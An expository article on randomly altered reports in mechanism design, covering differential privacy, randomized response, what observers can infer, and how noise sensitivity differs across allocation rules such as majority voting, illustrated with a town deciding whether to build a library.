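# Noisy reports in mechanism design: how much privacy they give and what they cost in efficiency

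## What does a mechanism learn about people, and why would they mind?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of a collective decision when the people it concerns have information that the rule-maker lacks. Auctions, elections and systems for assigning pupils to schools are all mechanisms. In each, people state what they want, and a fixed rule turns their statements into an outcome. Research in the field has traditionally focused on how to make honesty benefit the people who report. It has focused less on people who would rather not disclose the truth at all, even when lying gains them nothing. One way to accommodate them is to alter each statement at random before the rule-maker sees it, which produces a noisy report. Nobody can be sure afterwards what any one person said, but the decision is based on less accurate information. How much worse the decision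 becomes depends heavily on the rule.

### A town and its library

Suppose a town has to decide whether to build a library and asks each resident whether they value it highly. Pourbabaee and Echenique (2023), in *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise*, studied this kind of yes-or-no decision about a public good, meaning one that everybody gets or nobody does. The residents are the agents. An agent's type is her private information, here whether her value for the library is high or low. Her report is what she tells the town about her type, and it need not be true. The allocation rule turns everyone's reports into a decision, for instance "build if more than half the reports are favourable". A transfer is a payment an agent makes to the town or receives from it, based on the reports. A mechanism consists of an allocation rule and its transfers.

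In Pourbabaee and Echenique's model, a resident's type x is +1 or −1, and the library is worth (b + x)/2 to her, minus what she pays. The number b, between 0 and 1, measures how far the whole town leans towards building. If b = 1/2 and one unit is $100, a resident with a high value (x = +1) gains $75 from the library, and one with a low value (x = −1) loses $25, perhaps because of the traffic. Surplus is the sum of all residents' values for the chosen outcome. Payments cancel out because the town receives what the residents pay. An allocation is efficient if it maximizes surplus. If 300 of 1,000 residents have high values, building yields 300 × $75 − 700 × $25 = $5,000 and not building yields nothing, so building is efficient even though 700 residents would prefer the site empty. At b = 0, a high type gains exactly as much as a low type loses, so the efficient rule is a simple majority.

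The town cannot apply an efficient rule without learning the types. If it charges nothing, people have no reason to lie, because a favourable report makes the library more likely and only the high types want that. High types may have a reason to lie if the town wants the people who value the library to help pay for it. Suppose a favourable report raises the chance of building from 60% to 70%, which is worth $7.50 to a high type. If the town charges her more than $7.50 extra for reporting a high value, she does better by claiming a low one. A mechanism is incentive compatible when each agent does best by reporting truthfully, which in this example requires an extra charge of at most $7.50.

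The participation constraint, also called individual rationality, requires that each agent expect to be no worse off by taking part. A low type who faces a 60% chance of a building that costs her $25 expects to lose $15, so the town has to pay her at least that much. Pourbabaee and Echenique assume that a resident who refuses to take part ends up with zero. That assumption suits an auction better than a library, since a resident who ignores the questionnaire still lives next to the library if the town builds it.

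All of this is designed to get people to reveal their types. When it works, the town has a list of who values what, even though it needed only a count to make the decision.

### What a truthful auction gives away

The leak of private information is easier to see in an auction. In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding truthfully is best whatever the others do, because a bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she wins. Suppose she values the item at $90. If the top rival bid is $70, she wins and pays $70 with any bid above that, and misses a $20 gain by bidding below it. If the top rival bid is $95, she can win only by paying $95 for something worth $90 to her.

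Suppose three bidders value the item at $90, $70 and $40 and bid those amounts. The first wins and pays $70, which is exactly the runner-up's valuation. The auctioneer sees all three bids and so knows that the winner would have paid $20 more. An ascending auction produces the same winner and price but keeps the winner's valuation hidden because, as LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* explains, the bidding stops when the price reaches the second-highest value.

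New Zealand's government once sold radio spectrum by second-price auction and set no minimum price. One bidder who offered NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6, and another who offered NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000 (McAfee, *Auction Design for the Real World*). Public criticism followed, so the exposure of the bids hurt the seller. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) cites this criticism as a reason why a government might prefer to learn less about its bidders.

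More often, bidders are the ones who worry. In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) argue that sellers seldom use this format, despite its good theoretical properties, partly because of fear of cheating and especially because bidders have reasons not to bid truthfully. A firm that discloses its true costs shows rivals how good its technology is. It also shows the people it must negotiate with next exactly how far it can yield. For example, the winner of an oil lease still has to bargain with drilling contractors.

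Asking bidders better questions removes only part of this leak. Haupt and Hitzig's *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) defines contextual privacy as a standard under which the designer cannot distinguish two values of an agent that would have led to the same outcome. No procedure that questions bidders in sequence meets this standard for the second-price rule. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) shows that, with three or more bidders, the standard cannot be met even when only the losers' values need protection. A narrower guarantee is possible. For example, if the three bidders' values are 4, 3 and 1, the price is 3, and the auctioneer can run the sale without learning whether the lowest value was 1 or 2, though she may learn that it was not 3.

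### Who is looking, and what they might do

At least three kinds of observer matter, and they see different things. The designer (the town or the auctioneer) sees the reports. Other participants see their own part of the outcome, their own bill, and any questions the designer asked them. Outsiders, such as an insurer or a newspaper, see what the designer publishes.

Shielding people from one observer can expose them to another. In a descending auction, the price falls until somebody claims the item, so the auctioneer never learns the losing bids, but every loser sees the final price, which is the winner's bid. In a sealed first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the auctioneer sees every bid and a loser learns only that someone bid more. Gao and Tang proved that, for a wide class of rules, any procedure without randomness must either reveal more about a bidder to the auctioneer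 than the outcome requires or reveal more about the others to that bidder than the outcome discloses. This is because people can learn something from not being asked. If a town goes from door to door and stops once the library has its majority, the remaining residents don't have to answer, but they can infer that the matter was already settled. The town can hide this only by continuing to ask after it has the answers it needs.

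People have two kinds of reason to care, and the first is that the information may be used against them later. A seller who learns what a customer would pay can charge more next time. In the public case, Pourbabaee and Echenique point out that reporting a high value for one facility may bring higher taxes for related ones, so a resident who reports a high value for a playground may later pay more for a library. Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, describe companies that have experimented with basing prices on customers' purchase history or choice of technology. They also mention wider worries about access to health insurance and jobs.

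The other reason is that people dislike being exposed, even when it won't affect any later transaction. This concern is especially strong for public-health projects, since how much a person values a cancer-screening programme hints at how likely she thinks she is to need it.

Either motive can make a mechanism fail even if it is truthful in theory. Nissim and Xiao note in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* that a bidder in a second-price auction may misreport or stay away because she does not want her valuation to become the published price. They also describe a study that asks people whether they have syphilis. Those who do are less likely to take part, which skews the sample. The usual proof that honesty is optimal counts only the value of the outcome and the payment, so it does not cover these people. Some later models therefore include privacy in the agent's utility.

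### Differential privacy

The impossibility results for auctions apply to procedures that always reach the exact outcome the rule prescribes. A designer who accepts some randomness can instead limit how strongly the outcome can depend on any one person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) formalize this idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper.

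Write r for the full list of residents' reports, and r′ for a list that differs from r in one resident's entry. Let M be the mechanism, including any randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of lists and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(r′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The two lists of reports can be swapped, so the bound applies to both increases and decreases. The number ε is the privacy parameter, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the reports have no influence on the outcome. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the town builds the library with probability 60% when a certain resident reports a high value. If she reports a low value instead, the probability of no library can rise from 40% to at most about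 44%.

Plain majority rule fails this test for every ε. When the other residents split evenly, changing the last report can move the probability of a library from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by a finite factor can't give 1. Any rule without randomness fails for the same reason, unless it ignores all the reports.

The definition limits the ratio of probabilities because a limit on their difference could still allow a person's report to be completely exposed. Suppose a town of 1,000 people picks one resident at random and publishes her report under her name. Changing one person's report shifts the probability of any publication by at most 1/1,000, yet someone's report is exposed every time. A limit on the ratio rules this out, because changing a resident's report from "high" to something else lowers the probability of publishing her name with "high" from 1/1,000 to zero.

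Some authors compare a list that includes a person with the same list without that person, rather than two lists that differ in one person's answer. Changing an entry is the same as removing one and adding another, so a mechanism that satisfies the add-or-remove version at ε satisfies the change-one-entry version at 2ε. Anyone comparing values of ε across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

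The definition is useful to economists because it limits how much a person's report can change her expected later payoff. Let g(y) be what a resident will receive later, from anyone, if the outcome today is y. Her expected later payoff is the sum, over all outcomes, of the probability of each outcome times g(y). Changing her report multiplies each probability by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε, so if no payoff is negative, the sum changes by a factor in the same range. At ε = 0.1, a resident who expects $1,000 from her later dealings when she reports one way expects between about $905 and $1,105 when she reports the other way. The bound holds whatever the later dealings are, even if they are with a tax office or an insurer that does not exist yet, provided that the other parties learn about her report only through the outcome. Pai and Roth adopt this statement about payoffs as their definition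 of differential privacy, which is equivalent to the one about probabilities, and conclude that a person should be willing to take part in return for some small incentive.

The multiplicative bound assumes that payoffs are not negative. If later dealings can bring losses as well as gains, the two may cancel to an expected value of zero, and no multiple of zero can cover the nonzero expected value that a different report might give. For that case, Nissim and Xiao show that if the later payoff lies between −1 and 1, changing one report moves its expected value by at most 2(e^ε − 1), or roughly 2ε when ε is small.

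Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, states the guarantee as a promise to the person who supplies the data: "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". Taken literally, this is too strong, because at any ε above zero she may be affected a little. The promise also covers only the effect of her own data. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes will think her a worse risk, and Dwork and colleagues observe that this happens whether or not Alice took part. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful release of data can rule out harm of this sort. In her example, an observer already knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, and so learns her height once someone publishes the average. In the library case, a published finding that families with children overwhelmingly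 want the building gives information about every such family, including those that never answered.

The protection is also weaker for a secret that a whole group shares than for one that a single member keeps. If c people change their reports together, the factor becomes e^(cε), which is about 1.65 for a household of five at ε = 0.1.

### Whom the residents have to trust

The definition does not specify where the randomness enters. Under central privacy, residents give their true reports to a trusted party, which randomises only the outcome. Under local privacy, each report receives its noise before anyone else sees it, as in randomised response, an old survey technique in which respondents use a device such as a coin to disguise their answers. The same inequality then applies to each resident's message on its own, so the town would have received any given message from her with a similar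 probability if her true answer had been different.

*Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that central privacy assumes the party holding the data will not look at individual records or pass them on, and that nobody will break into its server. Noise in the published result doesn't protect people against a break-in, because the server stores their true reports. Under local privacy, an intruder would find only noisy reports. Google and Apple both chose local privacy for collecting data from users. It makes the results less accurate, however, because each person's report carries its own noise.

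Residents of a town may have less to fear from hackers than from the authority that holds their reports. Pourbabaee and Echenique argue that even a benevolent authority may later exploit what it knows about residents if it cannot bind itself in advance, and that an intermediary collecting the reports on its behalf may do the same. Gao and Tang class differential privacy as protection against outside observers, which is accurate for central differential privacy, but the local kind also protects people from the designer. Residents may not realise which kind they are getting. According to *Models Matter*, existing explanations of differential privacy fail to give people accurate expectations, which depend on whether it is local or central.

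Neither kind of guarantee fits without adjustment when each person gets their own result. A bidder has to find out whether she won, and that answer must depend on her bid. For such problems researchers use joint differential privacy, a weaker central guarantee that limits only how much one person's report can affect everyone else's results.

Secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods, lets residents jointly compute the result of the allocation rule without a trusted party or added noise, and nobody, including the town, sees anyone else's report. Gao and Tang list practical obstacles. Participants must understand the scheme or take it on faith, and in a spectrum auction the auctioneer must quickly solve a graph-colouring problem (labelling the points of a network so that linked points get different labels) in every round, so any slowdown could make encryption impractical.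 Even flawless encryption protects only the inputs, and the outcome can still reveal them. If the rule is to build a library only when every resident is in favour, then building it reveals every resident's type. In a second-price auction, the price the winner pays reveals the runner-up's bid, even if the bids were encrypted. Dwork makes the general point that secure computation can't protect privacy if the function being computed is itself disclosive.

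The two tools can be combined. NIST describes systems that compute a differentially private result under encryption. They need no trusted party and add about as little noise as the central arrangement, but computing under encryption is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

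## How much privacy does a randomly altered report give?

Adding noise to each answer before anyone else sees it is a much older idea than differential privacy. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for surveys on embarrassing subjects, where some people refuse to answer and others lie. Suppose an interviewer wants to know what share of a population belongs to group A rather than group B. She gives each respondent a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to her own group. A "yes" may come from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or from a member of B whose spinner landed on B. In another version, the spinner points to "true" or "false", and the respondent makes a matching true or false statement about her group. Warner showed that the two versions are statistically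 equivalent, though he thought respondents might react to them differently.

The true-or-false version matches the noisy report in the library example. The town receives a resident's report unchanged with probability 1 − δ and reversed with probability δ, the flip probability, which lies between 0 and 1/2. (Warner's p is 1 − δ.) At δ = 0 the town has an ordinary questionnaire, and at δ = 1/2 each report is a coin toss that carries no information. Warner described the choice between these extremes as a division of labour, since with more noise respondents disclose less and the interviewer has to question more of them. He noted that whether people then cooperate is an empirical question, so the calculations below assume that residents report truthfully and that only the spinner reverses reports.

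### From the flip probability to ε

A high type produces a "high" report with probability 1 − δ, and a low type produces one with probability δ. The ratio of the two is (1 − δ)/δ, and by symmetry the same ratio applies to a "low" report. Differential privacy requires this ratio to be at most e^ε. Setting the two equal gives

ε = ln((1 − δ)/δ), or equivalently δ = 1/(1 + e^ε).

At δ = 1/4 the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

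A resident can produce exactly this noise with two coins. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), a paper on a Google system for collecting statistics from web browsers, describes the procedure. The resident tosses the first coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she tosses the second coin to determine her answer. The second coin determines half of all answers, but half of those happen to be true, so δ is 1/4. In a one-coin version, she says "yes" on heads and tells the truth on tails. This protects people who say "yes", but only someone whose true answer is "no" can say "no", so the ratio for that answer is infinite and no finite ε bounds it.

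The guarantee extends from one report to the whole list. Each resident's noise is independent of everyone else's, so when one resident's answer changes, the probabilities of the other noisy reports stay the same and cancel out of the ratio. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no computation on differentially private data can weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the true answers. The town can therefore apply any allocation rule to the noisy reports, or even publish them with names attached, without changing ε.

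### What an observer can conclude

Bayes' rule relates ε to changes in an observer's beliefs. If we write the observer's belief that a resident is a high type as odds, 50% is 1:1 and 10% is 1:9. After seeing the resident's noisy report, the observer multiplies these odds by the ratio above. At δ = 1/4, a "high" report multiplies the odds by 3, so an observer who began at 1:1 ends at 3:1, or 75%, and one who began at 1:9 ends at 3:9, or 25%. A "low" report divides the odds by 3, which lowers the first observer's belief to 25% and the second's to about 3.6%.

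Pourbabaee and Echenique say the benefit to residents is that they can explain away any report as the result of a flip. How believable that excuse is depends on the starting belief as well as on δ. If 100 of 1,000 residents have high values, the town can expect 75 "high" reports from them and 225 from the 900 low types. Three quarters of the "high" reports are false, so a resident who blames the noise is probably right. If 900 residents have high values, fewer than 4% of the "high" reports are false, and the same excuse is hard to believe.

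The table gives δ and 1 − 2δ for several values of ε. The quantity 1 − 2δ measures how much of the signal remains, since replacing one low type in the town with a high type raises the expected number of "high" reports by that amount.

| ε | δ | 1 − 2δ | Belief after a "high" report, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Noisy answers needed to match 100 direct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.050 | 52.5% | 10.9% | about 40,000 |
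| 1 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 468 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 400 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.905 | 95.3% | 69.1% | 122 |

The last column is calculated from Warner's formula for the precision of a survey estimate, assuming an evenly split population. The third row is Warner's own example, in which 400 randomised answers estimate a share as precisely as 100 direct, truthful ones.

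Noise of a known size is easy to correct for in a total. If 300 of the town's 1,000 residents have high values, the expected number of "high" reports at δ = 1/4 is 225 + 175 = 400. If nobody had a high value, the noise would still produce 250 such reports on average, so the town subtracts 250 and doubles the remainder to get 300. The random flips give this estimate a standard deviation of about 27 residents.

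### More than two types

Now suppose that the town wants to know which of k brackets a resident's value falls into. The natural extension keeps the true bracket with probability

e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other k − 1 brackets at random, so that each false report has probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). The truth is then exactly e^ε times as likely as any particular false report. With ten brackets and ε = ln 3, a resident's true bracket gets through with probability 3/12, or only 25%, and each of the nine others appears with probability 1/12. Three quarters of the reports are false, yet the privacy guarantee is the same as with two types and a quarter of the reports false. To let 75% of true reports through with ten brackets, the town would have to accept a ratio of 27, or an ε of about 3.3.

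Warner suggested handling five income classes by asking five randomised questions, one for each class. A person who moves from one class to another changes two of her five true answers, so if each answer has δ = 1/4, the ratio for the whole set is 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 3 for a single question. Keeping the total privacy loss at ln 3 (a ratio of 3) requires raising δ to about 0.37 on every question.

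### Noise on a dollar amount

If residents report an amount of money, the noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution. Its density peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, in proportion to e^(−|y|/λ), where y is the noise and λ is its scale. The standard deviation is about 1.41 times λ. If two residents' true values are d dollars apart, their noisy reports follow the same curve shifted by d, so the probability of any given report differs between them by a factor of at most e^(d/λ).

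The guarantee has to hold even for the two possible values that are furthest apart. Dwork and colleagues therefore set λ to the global sensitivity divided by ε, where global sensitivity is the largest change that one person's report can make to a computed quantity. For a single report, that is the range of possible values. If the library may be worth anything from $0 to $100 to a resident, then at ε = ln 3, λ is $91 and the standard deviation is about $129, which is more than the range. A resident who values the library at $40 could easily appear to value it at −$60 or $150.

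If values can run to $1,000 instead of $100, the noise has to be ten times as large for everybody, even if only one resident has a value that high. The town can avoid this by capping reports at $100, but then it can't tell residents with the highest values from those just above the cap. The noise hides small differences between values better than the ε guarantee requires. With a range of $100 and ε = ln 3, a report is at most about 1.12 times as likely from someone with a value of $50 as from someone with a value of $40.

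### Could another kind of noise do better?

With two types, no other local method beats the flip. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) proves this by considering an observer who must guess a resident's type from her message. The observer can mistake a low type for a high one or a high type for a low one. At ε = ln 3, differential privacy requires that the probability of either error plus three times the probability of the other be at least 1. An observer who believes the flipped report makes each error with probability 1/4, so both sums equal the minimum of 1 (1/4 + 3/4).

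Anyone holding the flipped report can add further randomness to it and reproduce the message of any other method with the same ε. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. A town that collects flipped reports can therefore imitate whatever it would have decided with a different kind of noise. Laplace noise, for example, is larger than it needs to be here. If the library is worth either $75 or −$25 to each resident, Laplace noise at ε = ln 3 has a standard deviation of $129, compared with $87 for a flipped report rescaled to be right on average.

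With more than two types, the best method depends on ε and on what the designer wants to know. One common measure of how informative a report is is mutual information, the average amount by which the report reduces uncertainty about the type. It is measured here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Kairouz and colleagues prove that when ε is small enough, the most informative method divides the types into two groups of nearly equal probability and sends only a randomly flipped report of the group. When ε is large enough, the k-answer randomised response above is best.

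With ten equally likely brackets, for example, a flipped report of "upper five or lower five" carries 0.19 bits at ε = ln 3, and ten-answer randomised response carries 0.13. At ε = 3, the figures are 0.72 and 1.45. Kairouz and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen distributions over six types and found that the better of the two methods always achieved at least 75% of the maximum. These results concern information about types, however, and a designer who cares about surplus may rank the methods differently when there are more than two types.

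### Asking again

Everything so far assumes that each resident answers once. If the town repeats its survey and adds fresh noise to each answer at δ = 1/4, every "high" report multiplies an observer's odds that the true answer is "high" by 3, and every "low" report divides them by 3. After three "high" reports, an observer who began at 50% is at 27:1, or 96%. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of a respondent who says "yes" 75 times out of 100, about what one would expect if the true answer is "yes". The odds of "yes" are then 3^50 to 1, and the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1.4 × 10^−24. With Laplace noise, an observer can average the reports. The mean of 100 reports, each with a standard deviation of $129, has a standard deviation of only $13.

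Formally, the ε's add up. If a resident answers m questions with privacy parameter ε each, the answers together have parameter mε. This holds even when the questions differ or come from different organisations. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that share some patients and each publish results at ε without consulting the other. For those patients, the combined guarantee is 2ε. A resident's privacy therefore depends on the total ε across everything she answers, which no single town controls.

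One remedy is to draw the noise once, store the noisy answer and repeat it whenever the same question comes up. *RAPPOR* calls this memoization. An observer who sees the stored answer a thousand times learns no more than from seeing it once, so ε stays at ln 3. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) describes several protocols built on this idea. However, a long noisy answer that never changes can serve as an identifier that someone could use to track a person. Google's RAPPOR system therefore adds fresh noise to the stored answer each time it reports. An observer who averages many reports can remove the fresh noise but still recovers only the stored noisy answer.

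According to *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023), the protocols in Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Windows 10 used the remedy, memoization, but Apple's did not.

Memoization also works fully only if the true answer stays the same or changes unpredictably. Erlingsson and colleagues imagine a daily survey that asks people their age in days. The true answer changes each day, so each report gets fresh noise, but all the reports give evidence about the same date of birth. In such cases the collector has to stop after a certain number of reports or keep increasing the noise. A resident's value for a library presumably changes slowly, so a stored answer is suitable, provided the town asks the same question each time.

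### When other people's answers are informative

The beliefs in the table are correct if residents' types are independent, as they are in Pourbabaee and Echenique's model. In real towns, spouses often agree and neighbours often have similar incomes. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) studies how much an observer's odds about one person can change when other people's data are informative about her. With independent types, the odds change by at most a factor of e^ε. If n people's data always match, the limit is e^(nε), which is e^(2ε) for a pair of identical twins. At δ = 1/4, two "high" reports from such twins raise an observer's belief that they are high types from 50% to 90%.

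Weaker links between people's types have smaller effects. Suppose a resident and her neighbour have the same type with probability 80%, and an observer initially gives each a 50% chance of being a high type. A "high" report from the neighbour raises the observer's belief that the resident is a high type to 65%. If the resident also reports "high", that belief rises to 85%, compared with 75% from her report alone.

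Ghosh and Kleinberg also prove a general limit for weak correlation. They measure one person's influence on another as half the logarithm of the largest factor by which her type can change the probability of the other's, with everyone else's type held fixed. If the influences on each person add up to at most 1 − c, the reports change an observer's odds about anyone's type by a factor of at most e^(2ε/c). For two neighbours who match with probability 60%, c is about 0.8, and at ε = ln 3 the limit is a factor of about 16. This limit is loose, since two randomly flipped reports can change the odds by a factor of at most 3.7 in this case. As the total influence approaches 1, the limit grows without bound and no longer guarantees any privacy. In large networks, a slight increase in correlation can sharply increase what an observer learns.

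Even when ε is small, an observer can also infer things about people from the groups they belong to, such as the families with children who want the library. At ε = 0.1, a single report moves an observer's belief only from 50% to 52.5%. But a city that collects such reports from one million people can estimate the share of high types to within about one percentage point, and it can do nearly as well for parents alone if it knows who has children.

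Researchers disagree about whether to call this a loss of privacy. Ghosh and Kleinberg's measure compares an observer's beliefs before and after the outcome, so it counts every inference about a person. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that such a comparison treats even general knowledge as a violation. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and others make a similar argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They respond to a study that questioned the protection of US census data because analysts could predict people's ethnicity from their names and neighbourhoods. If a woman moves across the country, the prediction changes even though her ethnicity does not, so they conclude that the prediction describes a statistical pattern, not her own record.

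Noise on a resident's own report can't prevent such inferences, but she may still care about them. If the town raises taxes on parents after learning that most of them want the library, a parent pays the higher tax whether or not her report influenced the estimate. More noise on everyone's reports would protect her, but would also make it harder for the town to learn what it set out to learn.

### Worst-case and average measures

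The parameter ε limits how much any report can reveal, whatever the observer believed beforehand. Mutual information averages over reports and types, so it depends on how common each type is. At δ = 1/4, a report carries 0.19 bits when half the residents have high values and 0.07 bits when 10% do, while ε is ln 3 in both cases.

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a few people are seriously exposed. Suppose that half the residents have high values and that, instead of flipping reports, the town's system passes on each true report with probability 19% and otherwise sends a blank. The mutual information is again 0.19 bits, but about 190 of 1,000 residents have their types fully exposed. With flips, an observer who began at 50% can never become more than 75% sure of anyone's type. No finite ε bounds the privacy loss in this system, just as none does when one resident's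 report is published at random. Dwork and colleagues object to average measures for this reason, calling the approach a "lottery" that sacrifices a small number of people each time.

A small ε guarantees small mutual information, but not the other way around. Kairouz and colleagues show that for small ε, the most information a report can carry is proportional to ε². At ε = 0.1, with two equally likely types, that is about 0.002 bits. Some economists nevertheless limit an average quantity, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a seller's beliefs before and after a buyer's message. This suits a designer who cares more about typical disclosure than the worst case.

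## Why does the same noise damage some allocation rules more than others?

The flip probability δ determines how much privacy each resident gets, whatever the town does with the reports. How often the noise changes the decision depends on the rule. At δ = 1/4, noise changes 25% of decisions if the town follows one resident's report, about a third if a large town takes a majority vote, and half if the decision depends on whether the number of unfavourable reports is odd or even.

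A rule's noise sensitivity is the probability that noisy reports lead to a different decision than true reports would. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* (Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, 1999) began the explicit study of this quantity. O'Donnell (2021) explains it with an election in which officials record each vote wrongly with some small probability. Pourbabaee and Echenique care about it partly because a planner whose decisions often surprise people may lose credibility. But nobody sees the true reports, so residents will notice a changed decision only if they already know how their neighbours feel.

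The calculations below again assume truthful reports. Like these authors' work, they also assume that each resident is equally likely to be a high or a low type, independently of everyone else.

### Writing a rule as a sum

Let the decision D be +1 for building the library and −1 for not building it. D depends on the residents' types x₁, x₂ and so on, each of which is +1 or −1. One can write any such rule as a sum of products of types, with each product multiplied by a fixed coefficient. This sum is the rule's Fourier expansion, and the degree of a term is the number of types multiplied in it.

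Suppose three residents decide by majority. The eight possible lists of their types are equally likely. The coefficient of a term is the average of D times that term over the eight lists.

- Constant term: D is +1 in four lists and −1 in the other four, so the coefficient is 0.
- Degree 1: D equals x₁ in six lists and differs from it in the two where the others outvote the first resident. The coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2, and x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient.
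- Degree 2: reversing all three types leaves x₁x₂ unchanged but reverses D, so the lists cancel in pairs and the coefficient is 0. The same goes for the other two pairs of residents.
- Degree 3: x₁x₂x₃ equals D in the two unanimous lists and has the opposite sign in the six lists with a two-to-one split. The coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2.

The majority rule for three people is therefore

D = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

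For example, with two high types and one low type, the first three terms sum to ½ and the last term adds ½, so D = 1 and the town builds.

### What noise does to each term

The noisy version of x₁ is x₁ with probability 1 − δ and −x₁ with probability δ, so its average is (1 − δ)x₁ − δx₁ = (1 − 2δ)x₁. Because the flips are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so noise multiplies a term of degree d by (1 − 2δ)^d on average. At δ = 1/4, a degree-1 term shrinks to half its size, a degree-3 term to an eighth, and a degree-10 term to less than a thousandth.

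For two high types and one low type, the noisy decision at δ = 1/4 averages

½ × ½ × (1 + 1 − 1) − ½ × ⅛ × (−1) = 5/16.

A decision that averages 5/16 is +1 with probability 21/32, so noise reverses this vote 11/32 of the time, or 34%. The same calculation for a unanimous vote gives 5/32, or 16%. Three quarters of the lists have a two-to-one split, so the rule's noise sensitivity is ¾ × 11/32 + ¼ × 5/32 = 19/64, or about 30%.

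Larger rules do not require going through every list. The product of two different terms averages to zero over all lists, so only the squares of the coefficients matter. Let W_d be the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms of degree d, also known as the weight on that degree. The weights add up to 1 because D² is always 1, and

noise sensitivity = ½ × the sum over d of W_d × (1 − (1 − 2δ)^d).

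Majority of three has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4, which again gives 19/64 at δ = 1/4. A rule is more fragile when more of its weight is on high degrees.

| Rule | Weight on degree 1 | Decisions changed at δ = 0.01 | Decisions changed at δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resident decides | 100% | 1% | 25% |
| Majority of three | 75% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Majority of a very large town | 64% | 6.4% | 33% |
| Six rounds of committees (729 residents) | 18% | 9.4% | 45% |
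| Odd or even (very large town) | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the committee rule, residents form groups of three, and each group takes a majority vote. The results are then grouped in threes for another round of majority votes, and so on until one decision remains after six rounds. Each round raises the error rate. If each resident's vote has a 25% chance of being flipped, the error rate is 30% after the first round, 34% after the second and 45% after the last.

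The parity rule builds the project when the number of low types is even. Its expansion has a single term, the product of everyone's types. Flipping any one report reverses the decision, so in a large town the noisy decision is nearly a coin toss even at δ = 0.01.

Among rules that build half the time, noise sensitivity is lowest for those that always do what one resident wants or always do the opposite, because every other such rule has some weight above degree 1.

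We need the condition about building half the time because a rule that ignores all reports has a noise sensitivity of zero, and a rule that hardly ever builds comes close to zero. If ten residents build a library only when all are in favour, noise at δ = 1/4 changes 0.2% of decisions, since building is rare with or without noise. But when all ten really are in favour, noise blocks the library 94% of the time. This failure barely affects the overall rate, which averages over all lists of types.

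### Why a little noise changes many majority votes

When one resident decides, 1% noise changes 1% of decisions, but in a large majority vote it changes more than 6%, because many votes are close enough for the noise to reverse them. In a town of 10,001, the margin (the difference between the number of high types and the number of low types) has a standard deviation of about 100. At δ = 0.01, about 100 reports flip, and each moves the margin by 2, some up and some down. The total shift has a standard deviation of about 20, so it can reverse many of the votes with a margin below 20, which are common.

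The size of the shift and the share of changed decisions both grow with the square root of δ. When δ is small, the share is about (2/π)√δ, so halving it requires dividing δ by four. This weakens privacy, and protection is already weak at δ = 0.01, where ε is 4.6. Cutting the share of changed decisions from 6.4% to 3.2% would raise ε to 6.0.

For a very large town, the exact probability that noise reverses the outcome is arccos(1 − 2δ)/π. Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics*, derives it geometrically. By the central limit theorem, the true margin and the noisy margin, each divided by its standard deviation, behave like two normal variables with correlation 1 − 2δ. Drawing a random arrow in the plane and measuring how far it extends along two fixed directions produces such a pair if the angle between the directions has cosine 1 − 2δ. The two measurements have opposite signs when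 the arrow lands in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. At δ = 1/4 the angle is 60°, so the wedges cover 120°, or one third of the circle. At δ = 0.01 the angle is 11.5° and the wedges cover 6.4%.

### Majority is stablest

If no resident is to have much influence, a town that wants noise to change fewer decisions can do essentially no better than majority rule. A resident's influence is the probability that reversing her type alone would reverse the decision. It is 1 for a resident who decides alone, 1/2 in a majority vote among three and about 0.8% in a majority vote among 10,001.

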